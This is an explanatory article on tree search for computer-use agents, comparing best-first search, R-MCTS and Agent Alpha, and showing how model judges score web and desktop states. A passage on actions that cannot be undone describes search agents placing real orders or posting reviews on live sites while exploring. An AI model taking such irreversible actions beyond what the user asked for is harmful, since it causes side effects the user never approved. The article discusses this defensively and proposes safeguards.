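# Self-evaluation as the value function in tree search for computer-use agents

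## Computer-use agents, their tasks and tree search

A computer-use agent is a program in which a large AI model operates a computer by reading the screen and then clicking, typing or scrolling. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples. Most agents choose one action, carry it out, look at the new screen and choose the next, so an early wrong click can spoil every later step. Some systems instead try several actions from the same point, compare the resulting screens and continue from the most promising one. This is called tree search, and the rule that scores each point is called a value function. For websites and desktop programs, the score usually comes from a multimodal model, which takes images as well as text. The system shows the model the screens and asks how far along the task is. Using a prompted model as the value function in this way is called self-evaluation.

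Whether tree search helps depends on how accurate the scores are. A search that tries more actions reaches more finished tasks, but also more screens that only look finished. If the scoring model cannot tell the two apart, a wider search may just find failures that look more like successes.

### One task, from the first screen to the check

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a study of multimodal models as judges of agents, uses the example of adding the least expensive opaque phone case to a shopping cart. The agent starts on the shop's homepage. It receives a screenshot, often with a text outline of the page and a numbered box around everything it can click. It can click, hover, type, press a key, scroll, go back or forward, open an address, manage tabs, or stop. In a sensible run, the agent types "phone case" into the search box, sorts the results by price,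 scrolls past the transparent cases, opens the first opaque one, adds it to the cart and stops.

The benchmark only then runs its checker, a script that marks the task done or not done. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) prints the checker for a very similar task, buying the least expensive red blanket in the "Blankets & Throws" category. The script opens the most recent order and looks for a particular product code and the word "Red". An agent scores 0 whether it ordered the second-cheapest blanket or never left the homepage.

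Researchers describe computer-use tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes. Each has a set of states S, actions A and observations Ω, a transition function T: S × A → S that gives the next state for each state and action, and a reward function R. In VisualWebArena, R returns 1 at the final step if the agent reached the goal and 0 otherwise.

Partial observability makes scoring difficult. The state is everything true of the site or machine, including entries in the shop's database, but the agent sees only the screen. A banner may confirm that a phone case is in the cart, but the agent can't tell from it whether there is a cheaper one on the third page of results. Desktop tasks have the same problem. In one task from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the agent must delete Amazon's cookies from Chrome. The open web page can look the same before and after, so the checker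 reads the browser's cookie data instead.

The agent also gets no score during the task. Running the checker after every click would hardly help, because it detects only the finished task. After sorting the phone cases by price, the agent is closer to the goal than it was on the homepage, but the cart is empty in both states, so the checker would return 0 for both.

### The benchmarks and where agents stand

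Three benchmarks supply most of the tasks. VisualWebArena runs on copies of a classified-ads site, a shop and a Reddit-style forum, and every task requires looking at images. It builds on *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which covers a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system, plus a map and other tools. WebArena's checkers query a site's database, call its API or locate an element on a page. OSWorld uses a full desktop with office programs, a mail client and an image editor, and its 134 evaluation functions retrieve files, settings and cookies from the virtual machine after the run.

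| Benchmark | Tasks | Human success | Best agent at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (2023) | 812 | 78.24% | 14.41% |
| VisualWebArena (2024) | 910 | 88.7% | 16.4% |
| OSWorld (2024) | 369 | 72.36% | 12.24% |

The human figures for the two web benchmarks come from students who attempted samples of 170 and 230 tasks. In many of VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, the students did not look through all the candidate pages to find the cheapest product. Checking only the final screen would not reveal this error. VisualWebArena's checking scripts had errors too, including parsing bugs and wrong annotations that Andrade and colleagues had to fix.

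Agents have since passed the human score on OSWorld. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld and 75.7% on a new set of more than 300 tasks in which model judges assess intermediate subgoals. Andrade and colleagues reported a VisualWebArena score 20 percentage points above the previous best.

The short tasks flatter the agents, though. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026), in *OSWorld 2.0*, released 108 longer workflows in June 2026. One of them is an expense claim that draws on receipts, bank records and an email that arrives halfway through. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, against roughly two minutes in the first OSWorld. Its checkers divide each task into 27 checkpoints on average and apply them to the final state, which yields two different scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unfamiliar software, has the formulas.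 If task i earns a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that earns 1 on one task and 0.9 on another therefore has a partial score of 95% and a binary score of 50%. The gap on the real benchmark is large. Claude Opus 4.8, the best system in the June paper, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in full. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and completed 13.0%. Claude Opus 5 came out after these measurements. Some later papers, including *RSIAgent*, use only the 82 tasks that run offline, so comparisons with them need care.

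That gap matters more than the ranking for a value function. Most runs on *OSWorld 2.0* make real progress, but then the agent drops a constraint, overlooks a message, guesses instead of asking the user, or skips the final verification. Agents do worst on tasks where they must work out unstated information and keep it up to date. These runs are probably the hardest kind to score from screens, because much of what the screens show is correct.

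### A search tree in words

The case for search is that errors compound. An agent that commits to each action cannot easily recover from a bad one, but a search can return to an earlier state and try another action. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) applied search to realistic websites, acting on the site itself rather than predicting how it would respond.

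The phone-case task, with invented scores, shows how a tree grows. The root is the shop's homepage, from which the agent proposes three actions. Searching for "opaque phone case" leads to a results page that the value function scores at 0.5. Opening the accessories category scores 0.4, and scrolling down scores 0.1. The search continues from the results page with three more actions. Sorting by price scores 0.6, and opening the first product scores 0.55. Clicking "add to cart" beside the first product brings up a banner confirming that the item is in the cart, and this screen scores 0.9. If the search stops there and submits the run, the checker returns 0, because a cheaper opaque case is further down the list. Sorting by price was the branch that led to the goal.

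The branching factor is the number of actions the search tries from each state, which is three in this example. Depth is the number of steps it looks ahead, which is two here. With branching factor b and depth d, a complete tree has b + b² + … + bᵈ states below the root. The phone case example has 12, but a search with a branching factor of five and a depth of five has 3,905. Each state requires a real action on a real site and at least one model call, so the search also has a budget, which limits how many states it may examine. The example used seven states, including the homepage.

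So the value function does two jobs. It decides which small part of the tree the search ever visits, and it decides which of the visited states the agent finally settles on. Koh and colleagues write it as

vₜ = f_v(I, {o₁, …, oₜ}) ∈ [0, 1]

where I is the instruction and o₁ to oₜ are the screens up to that point. The number should estimate the expected reward of the current state. The formula takes screens and not states because the agent has no access to private parts of the state such as the site's database.

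To try another branch, the search has to return to an earlier state. OSWorld's virtual machines can restore a snapshot of the whole computer, and the web benchmarks run on private copies of sites. On a live shopping site, going back would not cancel a real order that the agent had placed while exploring.

### Why chess has a result to search towards

Tree search became well known through games. Deep Blue used a massively parallel search to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo combined search with neural networks to reach superhuman play in Go. Such programs also estimate the value of unfinished positions, but the rules determine from the board alone who has won. A program can therefore play positions out to the end millions of times and use the results to detect bad estimates.

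A shop's web page has no built-in win condition. Whether the task is done depends on both the page and the written instruction, which may be vague. For example, it may be unclear how opaque an "opaque phone case" must be. In a benchmark, a person settles such questions by writing a checker, which for OSWorld took about two hours of work per task, including examination. A new request from a user has no checker. A search outside a benchmark can therefore run indefinitely without ever receiving a true result, so the value function has to replace the win condition as well as provide the estimates.

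### Self-evaluation and its origin

The substitute came from work on grading finished runs. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a model the user's instruction, the agent's actions and its screenshots, and asked whether the agent had succeeded. A model used this way is called a judge. The whole-run version returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. For each action, the per-step version reports whether the task is now complete, the action made progress, or the action contributed nothing.

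The judge had two versions. One sent everything to GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model at the time. In the other, a smaller vision model described each screenshot in words and a language model reasoned over the descriptions. The vision model was not given the user's instruction. Including the instruction made it more likely to describe things that would have been relevant to the task but were not on the screen. This is an early sign that giving a judge the goal can lead it to report success that did not happen.

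Pan and colleagues used the verdicts to tell an agent when to retry and to select runs for training. Later systems put a similar judge inside the search and used it to score unfinished runs too. This is harder because a score given partway through a task has to predict how the task will end.

The term "self-evaluation" is used loosely. Often one model both proposes the actions and scores the results, but in Pan and colleagues' WebArena experiments the agent was a text-only GPT-4 and the judge was GPT-4V or a combination of other models. Koh and colleagues also ran searches in which Llama 3 chose the actions. Llama 3 cannot read images, so a different, multimodal model had to score the results.

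### Two rates for a judge

On WebArena, the GPT-4V judge's verdicts matched the checker's on 80.6% of runs, and the best combination of models reached 82.1%. Both figures are below the roughly 84% that a judge would score by rejecting every run, because the agent completed only about 15.6% of its tasks. On Android phone tasks, the best judge matched human verdicts on 92.9% of runs.

Reporting two separate rates avoids this problem. Suppose an agent makes ten runs, and the checker marks four as done and six as not done. The judge passes three of the four successful runs, so its true positive rate is 75%. It also passes three of the six failed runs, so its false positive rate is 50%. The true negative rate, the share of failed runs that the judge recognises as failed, is the remaining 50%. The judge that rejects everything has a true negative rate of 100%, but its true positive rate of zero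 shows that it never recognises a successful run.

The chance that a run passed by the judge really succeeded also depends on the share of all runs that succeed. In the example, the judge passes six runs, and half of them are real successes. If the judge's two rates stay the same but only one run in ten succeeds, the judge will pass on average 0.75 successful runs and 4.5 failed ones, so only about one pass in seven is a real success. A search over a hard task produces roughly this proportion of successes to failures.

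Whether it is worse to reject a successful run or accept a failed one depends on how the system uses the verdict. In Pan and colleagues' retry experiments, rejecting a successful run appeared to be worse, since the agent then had to repeat a task it had already completed and nearly always failed the second time. When a failed run was accepted, the agent lost only the chance to try again. In a tree search, accepting a failure can be worse, because the search may choose a failed state with a high score over a branch that would have finished the task.

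## Best-first search guided by the model's averaged verdict

Koh and colleagues published their tree search in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. It is a best-first search, which always examines the highest-scoring waiting state next. In the main experiments, the scores come from GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model from May 2024. Researchers building later web agents have borrowed the scoring scale, replaced the backtracking method, or used the search as a baseline.

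### One round of the search

The search uses a priority queue, a list of waiting states sorted by score. It also records the best state so far and counts the states it has scored. The start state has to go into the queue first, although the published pseudocode omits that line. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Take the state with the highest score off the queue and operate the website to reach it.
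2. Ask the model to score that state, and record it as the best so far if it beats every earlier score.
3. Stop if the score has reached a threshold θ, or if the search has now scored 20 states.
4. Otherwise, ask the agent for five possible next actions and add the states they lead to to the queue, unless the branch has already reached the maximum depth of five.

When a search stops, the agent moves to the best state and can start a new search from there, so the budget of 20 applies to each search rather than to the whole task. To save money, Koh and colleagues let the agent commit to at most five actions per task. With this limit, the agent can't complete some tasks, since people usually need ten or more actions for the ones labeled hard in VisualWebArena.

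To choose the five actions, the search gives the agent model the same prompt 20 times, with sampling settings that let the answers vary. The model reasons step by step before naming one action each time. The search keeps the five most frequent actions, so one that appears only once may drop out even if it is right. Repeated sampling also limits variety. Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, a later tree-search system, found that repeated samples from one prompt tend to resemble each other. Their agent instead varies the prompt, for example by changing how much of the history it includes, and merges actions that would have the same effect.

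A new state enters the queue with its parent's score because the model has not scored it yet. Scoring all five children at once would require the agent to return to the parent before trying each one, which is slow. Using the parent's score saves this time only if the search delays each action until its turn in the queue, but the pseudocode executes all five immediately.

The borrowed score affects the order of the search. In the phone-case task, suppose the homepage scores 0.3. Its three actions all enter the queue at 0.3. The search types the query, and the results page scores 0.5. The next actions from there enter at 0.5, ahead of the accessories category, which stays at 0.3 whatever is on that page. The search then adds the first case to the cart, and the confirmation screen scores 0.9. Every action from the cart screen enters at 0.9, while sorting by price is still queued at 0.5. With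 a branching factor of five, the search can use its next five visits, out of a budget of 20, on actions from one overrated screen. If those visits all score badly, the search goes back to the results page, but the cart screen remains the highest-scoring state found so far.

### The scoring prompt

Koh and colleagues adapted the prompt from Pan and colleagues' judge. The model receives the user's instruction, the most recent screenshots, the agent's earlier actions, its latest response and the current web address. The number of screenshots equals the search depth, which is five in the main experiments, while Pan and colleagues' prompt included only the current screenshot. The model needs the earlier screenshots for some tasks, such as checking that the agent ended on the page for the second item in the second row of a page it saw before.

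The prompt sorts tasks into three types and gives each a rule for success.

| Task type | Typical request | Rule for success |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | "Tell me", "what is", "list out" | The agent stops with an answer that contains the information, or states that it is unavailable |
| Site navigation | "Find", "show me", "navigate to" | The last screenshot and the web address match the exact page; naming the item or listing it on a search page is not enough |
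| Content modification | Change a page or a setting | The agent has committed the change; a review that it wrote but did not post is a failure |

Under the rules, any response other than the stop action counts as a failure in an information-seeking task. A page that shows the answer can therefore be rated no higher than "on the right track" until the agent stops and reports it.

The rules help less with the steps before that. Adding a phone case to a cart fits content modification best, and that rule requires the model to check that the agent clicked the button. No rule requires it to consider the pages the agent never opened, where there may be a cheaper case.

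The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a status of success or failure and says whether the agent is on the right track. Success scores 1, failure on the right track scores 0.5, and any other failure or an answer in the wrong format scores 0. Pan and colleagues' whole-run judge had no middle value. Koh and colleagues also wrote more detailed success rules than their predecessors. They thought a search needed a more accurate scorer because it compares many neighbouring states, while a whole-run judge compares a few finished runs.

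The scorer gets screenshots but not the text outline of the page that the agent reads. Koh and colleagues suspect this is one reason search helped more on VisualWebArena, where every task involves images, than on WebArena. They expect adding the outline would improve the scores, though each call would cost more.

### Twenty verdicts in one number

The same prompt can produce "success" once and "failure" the next time. The search therefore samples 20 verdicts for each state, each with its own reasoning, and takes the average. The idea comes from self-consistency prompting, in which a model answers one question several times and the system combines the answers. If S of the 20 verdicts are "success" and P are "failure, but on the right track", the score is

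v = (S + 0.5 × P) / 20

With 6 successes, 10 on track and 4 failures, the score is (6 + 5) / 20 = 0.55.

A single verdict allows only three scores, so many states would tie. Averaging twenty verdicts allows 41 scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025. It also reduces the effect of random differences between samples, but it may not correct a mistake that most of the samples share.

However, the average loses information. Suppose the agent has sorted the phone cases by price, and all 20 verdicts are "on the right track". The score is 0.5. Now suppose it has put a case in the cart, but it's unclear whether this is the cheapest one, so ten verdicts are "success" and ten are "failure". The score is again 0.5, and the search treats the two states as equally good. But the agent should carry on from the sorted list, whereas with the case in the cart it should check the other prices before doing anything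 else.

The number therefore mixes progress with doubt about completion. Koh and colleagues describe it in one place as an estimate of the expected reward and in another as the likelihood that the current state is a goal state. Twenty verdicts of "on the right track" average to 0.5, which fits neither description well. Each verdict classifies the task as unfinished, so the likelihood that the state is a goal state should be close to zero. An expected reward of 0.5 would mean that half of such states lead to success, but Koh and colleagues assigned 0.5 to the label rather than deriving it from outcomes.

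The same ambiguity affects a score reported in their paper. On WebArena task 14, set in a shop's content-management system, the best state scored 0.68, which with 20 verdicts must be 0.675 rounded up. That score could come from seven successes and thirteen verdicts of "on the right track", or from thirteen successes, one "on the right track" and six failures. Recording all three counts would distinguish these cases without extra model calls.

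### When no state reaches the threshold

In task 14, the agent had four plausible actions at the first step. The search explored beyond them until it had used up its budget of 20 states, none of which scored 1.0. The agent then committed to the four-action path that ended at 0.68, and the checker marked the task as done. Koh and colleagues take this as a sign that search can help even when the value function is imperfect.

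We can't tell from a single success how often a score of 0.68 is right. The rule also has no minimum score, so if the best of 20 states scores 0.2, the agent still moves there.

The search probably runs out of budget often. The discussion of task 14 implies a threshold of 1.0, which a state meets only if all 20 verdicts are "success". If each verdict has a 95% chance of recognising a finished task, all 20 do so with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 90% per verdict, the probability drops to about 12%. A search with this threshold would often reach a finished state, carry on, and return to it only if nothing else scored higher. In practice, choosing the highest-scoring state matters more than the threshold.

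Ties matter for the same reason, and the two published versions of the algorithm handle them differently. In the main text, a new state replaces the best one only if its score is higher, so the agent keeps the earliest of the tied states. In the pseudocode, an equal score is enough, so the agent keeps the latest. If the sorted list and the doubtful cart both score 0.5, the one the agent keeps depends on the version used.

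### Going back by starting again

To reach a state on another branch, the search resets the environment to the task's starting point and repeats every action that leads there. Each entry in the queue is therefore a list of actions from the start and a score. Revisiting a state five actions deep takes five actions, even if the agent was on a neighbouring page just before the reset.

The browser's back button would be quicker, but it can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed. In the phone-case task, the agent may have scrolled past the transparent cases before it found an opaque one. After going back, it could be at the top of the list again, where its next planned click no longer matches the page. The back button also doesn't remove items from the cart.

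Replay relies on the same actions always leading to the same state. Dihan and colleagues point out that real pages load their parts at different times and change their content, so a replay can fail or end up somewhere else. *WebOperator* looks for checkpoints, which are pages with their own web address that look the same after a refresh. The agent jumps to the nearest checkpoint and repeats only the remaining steps. It does this in a second browser tab, where it compares the page with a stored copy before every action and abandons the return if they don't match. About 40% of the WebArena tasks it completed involved at least one return to an earlier state. The evidence for the second tab is weaker, since adding it raised completed tasks only from 91 to 93 out of 155. On sites that change constantly, every return may fail, leaving the agent to take one step after another without backtracking.

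A full search can take 400 verdicts, 20 for each of 20 states, and up to 380 sampled action proposals, because the search doesn't sample actions from the last state. Koh and colleagues say that search takes up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent without it, apparently counting each batch of samples as one call. Proposing actions takes about twice as much compute as scoring, since the agent's prompt includes worked examples and a text description of the page.

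*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the delay on 233 VisualWebArena tasks. It compared the search with an agent that takes one action at a time and with the paper's own system, WebDreamer, which predicts the outcomes of actions instead of trying them. All three used GPT-4o.

| Site | Measure | One action at a time | Tree search | WebDreamer |
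|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified ads | Actions | 3.4 | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| | Seconds | 68.3 | 749.2 | 183.6 |
| Forum | Actions | 5.1 | 13.6 | 5.2 |
| | Seconds | 83.5 | 972.1 | 233.7 |
| Shop | Actions | 4.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| | Seconds | 87.7 | 785.7 | 179.4 |

The search took 12 to 16 minutes per task, compared with about a minute and a half or less without it. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024), which also replaces real exploration with prediction, reports a similar average of 748 seconds for the search and 140 seconds for its own agent. The search cost 6.8 times as much in API fees as that agent because it sends images to the model. These times come from 2024 models. Faster models would return verdicts sooner, but they would not make a website reset any faster.

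### Actions that cannot be undone

Going back to an earlier state depends on the benchmarks' private copies of websites. Each WebArena site comes as a Docker image, a package containing the site's code and database. Zhou and colleagues reset a site by deleting the running copy and starting a new one from the image, which removes every order and post an agent has made. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes a toolkit that automates this reset before the next agent's turn.

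A full reset of this kind is more practical between evaluations than between branches. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) reports that restarting the WebArena sites normally takes minutes. All tasks share one copy of each site, and the official advice is to restart after running the whole benchmark. Until then, changes made during one task remain visible in later tasks.

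A search may have to backtrack up to 19 times before it commits to an action, and an average of 12 to 16 minutes per task allows only a few full restarts. The reset that Koh and colleagues describe returns the agent to the task's initial state, often the site's homepage. If that reset doesn't also restore the database, side effects carry over from branch to branch. An agent that adds a phone case to the cart during the search and then replays the same path at the end would have two in the cart.

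Live websites can't be reset this way. Gu and colleagues note that an agent on a single shopping site could place an order, create an account or change privacy settings, and could not easily reverse any of these actions. They tested WebDreamer on two benchmarks of live sites but could not run the tree search there.

The success rules make this harder to avoid. For a task that changes content, such as writing a review, the scoring prompt counts the task as a success only after the agent has posted the review. The agent therefore has to take an irreversible action to reach the state with the top score. On a live site, the search would have to post the review before it could score the result, and might then post a different one from another branch.

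Koh and colleagues suggest several remedies. A classifier could predict which actions are destructive (irreversibly change the site), and the search would not take them. Developers who know a site well could put certain pages off limits by hand. The value function could include the same constraints. The agent could also search inside a world model, which predicts what an action would do. Search may suit programming or spreadsheets better than websites, since the agent can always undo its work there.

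The value function can't enforce the constraint in time, because it scores a state only after the agent has reached it, when the order is already in the shop's database. The constraint has to be checked before the agent clicks. Dihan and colleagues therefore score actions before carrying them out, estimating how far each would advance a checklist of subgoals. *WebOperator* also flags most button clicks, and any press of the Enter key, as possibly destructive, and delays them while safer actions are available. After the agent acts, it inspects the network traffic to see whether the browser sent a request of the kind that usually changes server data. Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to be destructive, so the filter delays many harmless ones.

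When an action does change the server's data, *WebOperator* marks all earlier states as invalid and starts a new tree from the current page, so that the search doesn't try to return to states that no longer exist. In the phone-case task, clicking "Add to cart" would probably trigger this reset, and the search could no longer return to the unsorted results. The agent might still find the cheaper case from the cart page, but it would also have to remove the first one, because starting a new tree doesn't undo the click.

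WebDreamer uses a world model, which writes a short description of how each candidate action would change the page. GPT-4o then scores the description on the scale from Koh and colleagues, with 1 for complete, 0.5 for on track and 0 for incorrect, and the system averages the scores over several predictions. The agent carries out only the action with the highest average, so the rejected actions have no side effects. On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer took about a quarter of the time that tree search did and completed slightly fewer tasks. However, GPT-4o scores a predicted result rather than the real one, so errors in the description carry over into the score.

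Those errors grow as the model looks further ahead. When Gu and colleagues had WebDreamer look two or three steps ahead, its advantage over the one-action agent shrank. The model proposed actions that suited the task but were not available on the page it had just predicted, and the imagined paths became hard to tell apart because they all looked more or less correct. They settled on looking one step ahead.

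## Monte Carlo tree search and scoring by comparison

A best-first search can use much of its search budget around one overrated screen, as it did with the cart confirmation in the phone-case task. Monte Carlo tree search records how often it has tried each action and what scores followed, and it returns to less-explored branches even when another branch scores higher. The original version, designed for games, evaluated a position by playing quick, partly random moves until one side won. Websites don't provide a win or loss, so the web and desktop versions use a model's score instead.

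### One iteration on the phone-case task

The search repeats four steps: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup. Selection starts at the root and walks down the tree. In each state s, it takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average score so far after taking action a in state s. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search took action a there. The square root is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its size. An untried action has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every action once before it repeats any.

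When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, expansion adds a new state by carrying out an action the agent proposes. Evaluation gives that state a score v. Backup then returns along the path to the root and updates every action on it:

N(s, a) ← N(s, a) + 1

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + (v − Q(s, a)) / N(s, a)

This keeps Q at the mean of all the scores found below an action.

Suppose the search has tried each of the homepage's three actions once, with scores of 0.5 for typing the query, 0.4 for opening the accessories category and 0.1 for scrolling. With c = 1, all three have the same bonus, so the search selects the query. On the results page it adds the first case to the cart, and the model scores the confirmation screen at 0.9. Backup raises the query's average to 0.7. The homepage now looks like this:

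| Action | Average score | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type the query | 0.70 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.53 |
| Open the category | 0.40 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.58 |
| Scroll down | 0.10 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.28 |

The next iteration opens the category, although the cart screen has the highest score in the tree. With c = 0.5, the query would be selected instead, by 1.12 to 0.99. Even then, the search would sort the results by price before going deeper from the cart, because it hasn't tried sorting yet. It therefore leaves the overrated screen sooner than a best-first search does, but how soon depends on c, which someone has to choose.

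Every iteration also has to return the site to the selected state. In *EXACT*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024) ran Koh and colleagues' best-first search on 20 classified-ads tasks and found a backtracking fault in 40% of them. The numbers that the system places on clickable elements had changed after backtracking, so a planned click could hit the wrong element. One cause was that the reset did not clear past searches from the site's database, so exploring one branch altered the pages of another. Yu and colleagues matched the elements by the words attached to them, which cut the share of affected tasks to 10%. The success rate on this small sample was 45% before and after their changes to the browser.

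### Choosing the most-visited action

Yu and colleagues call their method reflective Monte Carlo tree search (R-MCTS). GPT-4o proposes the actions and scores the states. The system builds a tree from the current page, uses it to choose one action, takes that action and starts a new tree from the resulting page. On VisualWebArena, each tree considers up to five actions per state and looks up to five steps ahead. The system searches for at most five minutes before each action and takes at most five actions per task.

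R-MCTS takes the action it has visited most often, whereas Koh and colleagues' agent moves to the state with the highest score. In R-MCTS, a single score of 0.9 doesn't lead to many further visits unless the screens below it also score well. This protects against one mistaken high score only when the tree is reasonably large. Yu and colleagues varied the budget from 2 to 15 states per tree, and with five actions to choose from, one extra visit can decide which one the agent takes.

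The selection formula differs from the standard one as well:

Q(s, a) + c · P(a|s) · √(total visits to all actions in s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(a|s) is the probability that the agent model proposes action a in state s. Suppose the search has tried actions from a page 20 times in total, and one particular action only once. With c = 1, the standard bonus for that action is about 1.73. The R-MCTS bonus is 1.12 if the model proposes the action half the time and 0.11 if it proposes the action 5% of the time. If the model rarely proposes sorting by price, the search will therefore rarely explore it, unless the states that follow it score high enough to make up the difference.

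Yu and colleagues first computed scores the same way as in the best-first search, by averaging 20 verdicts. Averaging did not correct mistakes that appeared in most of the verdicts.

### Arguing for and against a state

The second scorer in R-MCTS is meant to catch such mistakes. Yu and colleagues call it multi-agent debate, although neither side answers the other. In one call, GPT-4o gives the most convincing evidence, in at most 100 words, that the agent is not on the right track. In another, it argues the opposite. A third call receives the task, the screenshots and both arguments, with a warning that either may be wrong, and returns one of five status codes. Code A means the agent has stopped with the correct answer, B that it is very close to finishing, and C that it needs a few more actions. The system converts the code into a number.

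In the published example, the user wants the cheapest red Toyota priced between $3,000 and $6,000, and the agent has just searched for "red Toyota". The argument against success is that the results include cars of the wrong colour and outside the price range. The argument for success is that the results include two relevant cars, but one of them costs $6,500, over the user's limit. In the final call, the model chose C because the agent hadn't yet identified the cheapest car. That verdict is sensible, but the example also shows that a model told to argue for success can offer evidence that doesn't support it.

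The codes separate some states that get the same score on the three-level scale. For example, a sorted list of phone cases would probably get C, while a cart with a doubtful case in it might get B. But one final verdict can take only five values, so more states will tie than with an average of 20 verdicts.

A deeper limit is that all three calls use the same model and screenshots. Yu and colleagues inspected 80 search trees by hand and found cases in which GPT-4o mistook the cheapest item on the current page for the cheapest on the whole site. If the other pages are missing from both arguments, there is no reference to them in the third call's prompt.

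### Reflections from earlier tasks

After each task, R-MCTS looks for actions whose results differed from what the model first thought. It ranks them by

error = |V(next page) − Q(page, action)|

V is the model's score for the page that followed the action, and Q is the average the tree had recorded for the action by the end of the search. The system reviews the three actions with the largest errors. For each one, it prompts GPT-4o for the expected outcome, shows it the actual page, and prompts it for a short lesson. The system also picks the state with the largest scoring error and compares the model's expected actions from that state with the actions the agent took.

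The lessons go into a database, indexed by the task and the page. In later tasks, the system retrieves up to two of the most similar lessons above a minimum similarity and adds them to the prompts for proposing actions and scoring states. Yu and colleagues' examples include the lessons that "watercraft" was too broad a search term and that the site has no direct filter for colour. An agent working through a benchmark this way gains experience of its sites that an agent starting afresh on every task doesn't have.

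Q is an average of the model's own later scores, so the error formula doesn't use the checker and measures only whether the model's scores are consistent with each other. The published pseudocode records success or failure at the end of a task but doesn't pass that result to the step that writes the reflections.

Suppose GPT-4o gives 0.9 to the cart with the wrong phone case in it, and 0.9 to every page after that. V and Q agree, so the error is zero and nothing triggers a review of the mistake. Reflection can help when a page looked promising but led nowhere, because the later pages supply new evidence. It is much less likely to produce a lesson when a failed attempt looks successful all the way to the end.

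### Fewer duplicates and longer steps

*Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) applied Monte Carlo tree search to desktop tasks and reported a success rate of about 77% on OSWorld with GPT-5.2. It redesigned the search's actions, scoring and backup step.

When Agent Alpha expands a state, it generates candidate actions one at a time and rejects any that duplicates an earlier one. Tang and colleagues give the example of two clicks on the same download button, at positions (300, 450) and (300, 452), of which the search should keep only one. This doesn't quite fit their description of the method, which says that the comparison preserves coordinates and so would treat the two clicks as different. Either the comparison tolerates small differences in position, or duplicates like this get through. In their main experiments, each state gets at most five actions, but a state with only two distinct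 options gets two branches.

Agent Alpha can also treat several actions as a single step in the tree. To search for a product, an agent clicks the search box, types the query and presses Enter. The click alone changes almost nothing on the screen, so a model might score it as useless. With grouping, the agent still chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, but only the final screen becomes a state in the tree. Tang and colleagues used groups of five for long tasks that involve several programs. The search can't return to a point inside a group, so one bad click can spoil the other four actions.

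With 20 iterations and up to five new states in each, Agent Alpha can score up to 100 states per task, five times as many as one of Koh and colleagues' searches allows. For tasks that involve several programs, the limit is 15 iterations, but grouping actions in fives allows up to 375 individual actions.

### Scoring siblings together

Agent Alpha needs a screen for each of those states because it scores all the children of a state in one call. Koh and colleagues score each state separately. Tang and colleagues argue that separate scores are unstable because a small change in the prompt can move a score by more than the difference between two similar actions. Scoring the alternatives together gives the model a common reference.

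Before the comparison, another prompt describes what each action changed. The model receives the screenshots from before and after, with a red circle where the agent clicked and an enlarged view of that area. Tang and colleagues tell it never to assume that an action worked without clear evidence. The scoring call then receives the instruction, the starting screenshot, and a list of changes and a final screenshot for each alternative. It returns one number per alternative, on this scale:

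| Score | Meaning in the scoring prompt |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | The task is finished or almost finished |
| −0.5 to 0.9 | The agent is much closer to the goal |
| 0 to 0.5 | The agent is somewhat closer |
| −0.5 to 0 | The agent is hardly any closer, or is heading the wrong way |
| −1.0 to −0.5 | The actions did damage or were entirely mistaken |

The second row overlaps the two below it. Tang and colleagues probably meant 0.5 to 0.9. If they ran the prompt as printed, a score of −0.2 could mean either significant progress or no progress.

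The prompt requires visible proof that a task is done, so the model must not treat the agent's claim as enough. If the agent ran a command to check its work, the output has to appear in the screenshot. This should prevent some false positives, but it doesn't help when the missing fact, such as the price of a cheaper phone case, is on a page the agent never opened.

Requiring this kind of proof can also penalize a correct result that doesn't show on the open page, such as deleted cookies. Agent Alpha's action prompt addresses this with an instruction to make results visible, giving the reason that invisible changes count as failures. OSWorld's checkers don't fail a change for being invisible, but the instruction may lead the agent to open the cookie list, which would give the scorer visible evidence.

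The top score is a bigger problem because it covers a task that the agent "completes or nearly completes", while the checker gives no credit for a nearly completed task. An unsubmitted order form with every field filled in and a submitted order could both score 1.0. If the search reaches the unsubmitted form first, submitting it can't raise the score.

Tang and colleagues also tell the model to give different scores to alternatives that look very similar, unless it can't distinguish them at all, and to look for unnecessary steps or "minor visual improvements". A search needs some way to break ties, but if two carts each contain the wrong phone case, one still gets a higher score, and the gap may reflect how tidy the pages look.

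Because the model compares actions only within a group, scores from different groups may also not be comparable. Suppose all five actions from one page are poor and all five from another are good. The model scores each group in a separate call, so it might give the best poor action 0.8 because that action is better than its siblings, and give the third-best good action 0.6. The verbal scale should limit this effect, but the search treats the two scores as directly comparable.

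### Maximum backup and the selection formula

The choice of backup decides how much such a number matters further up the tree. R-MCTS uses the mean. In Agent Alpha, a new score V_new changes each earlier state v on the path by

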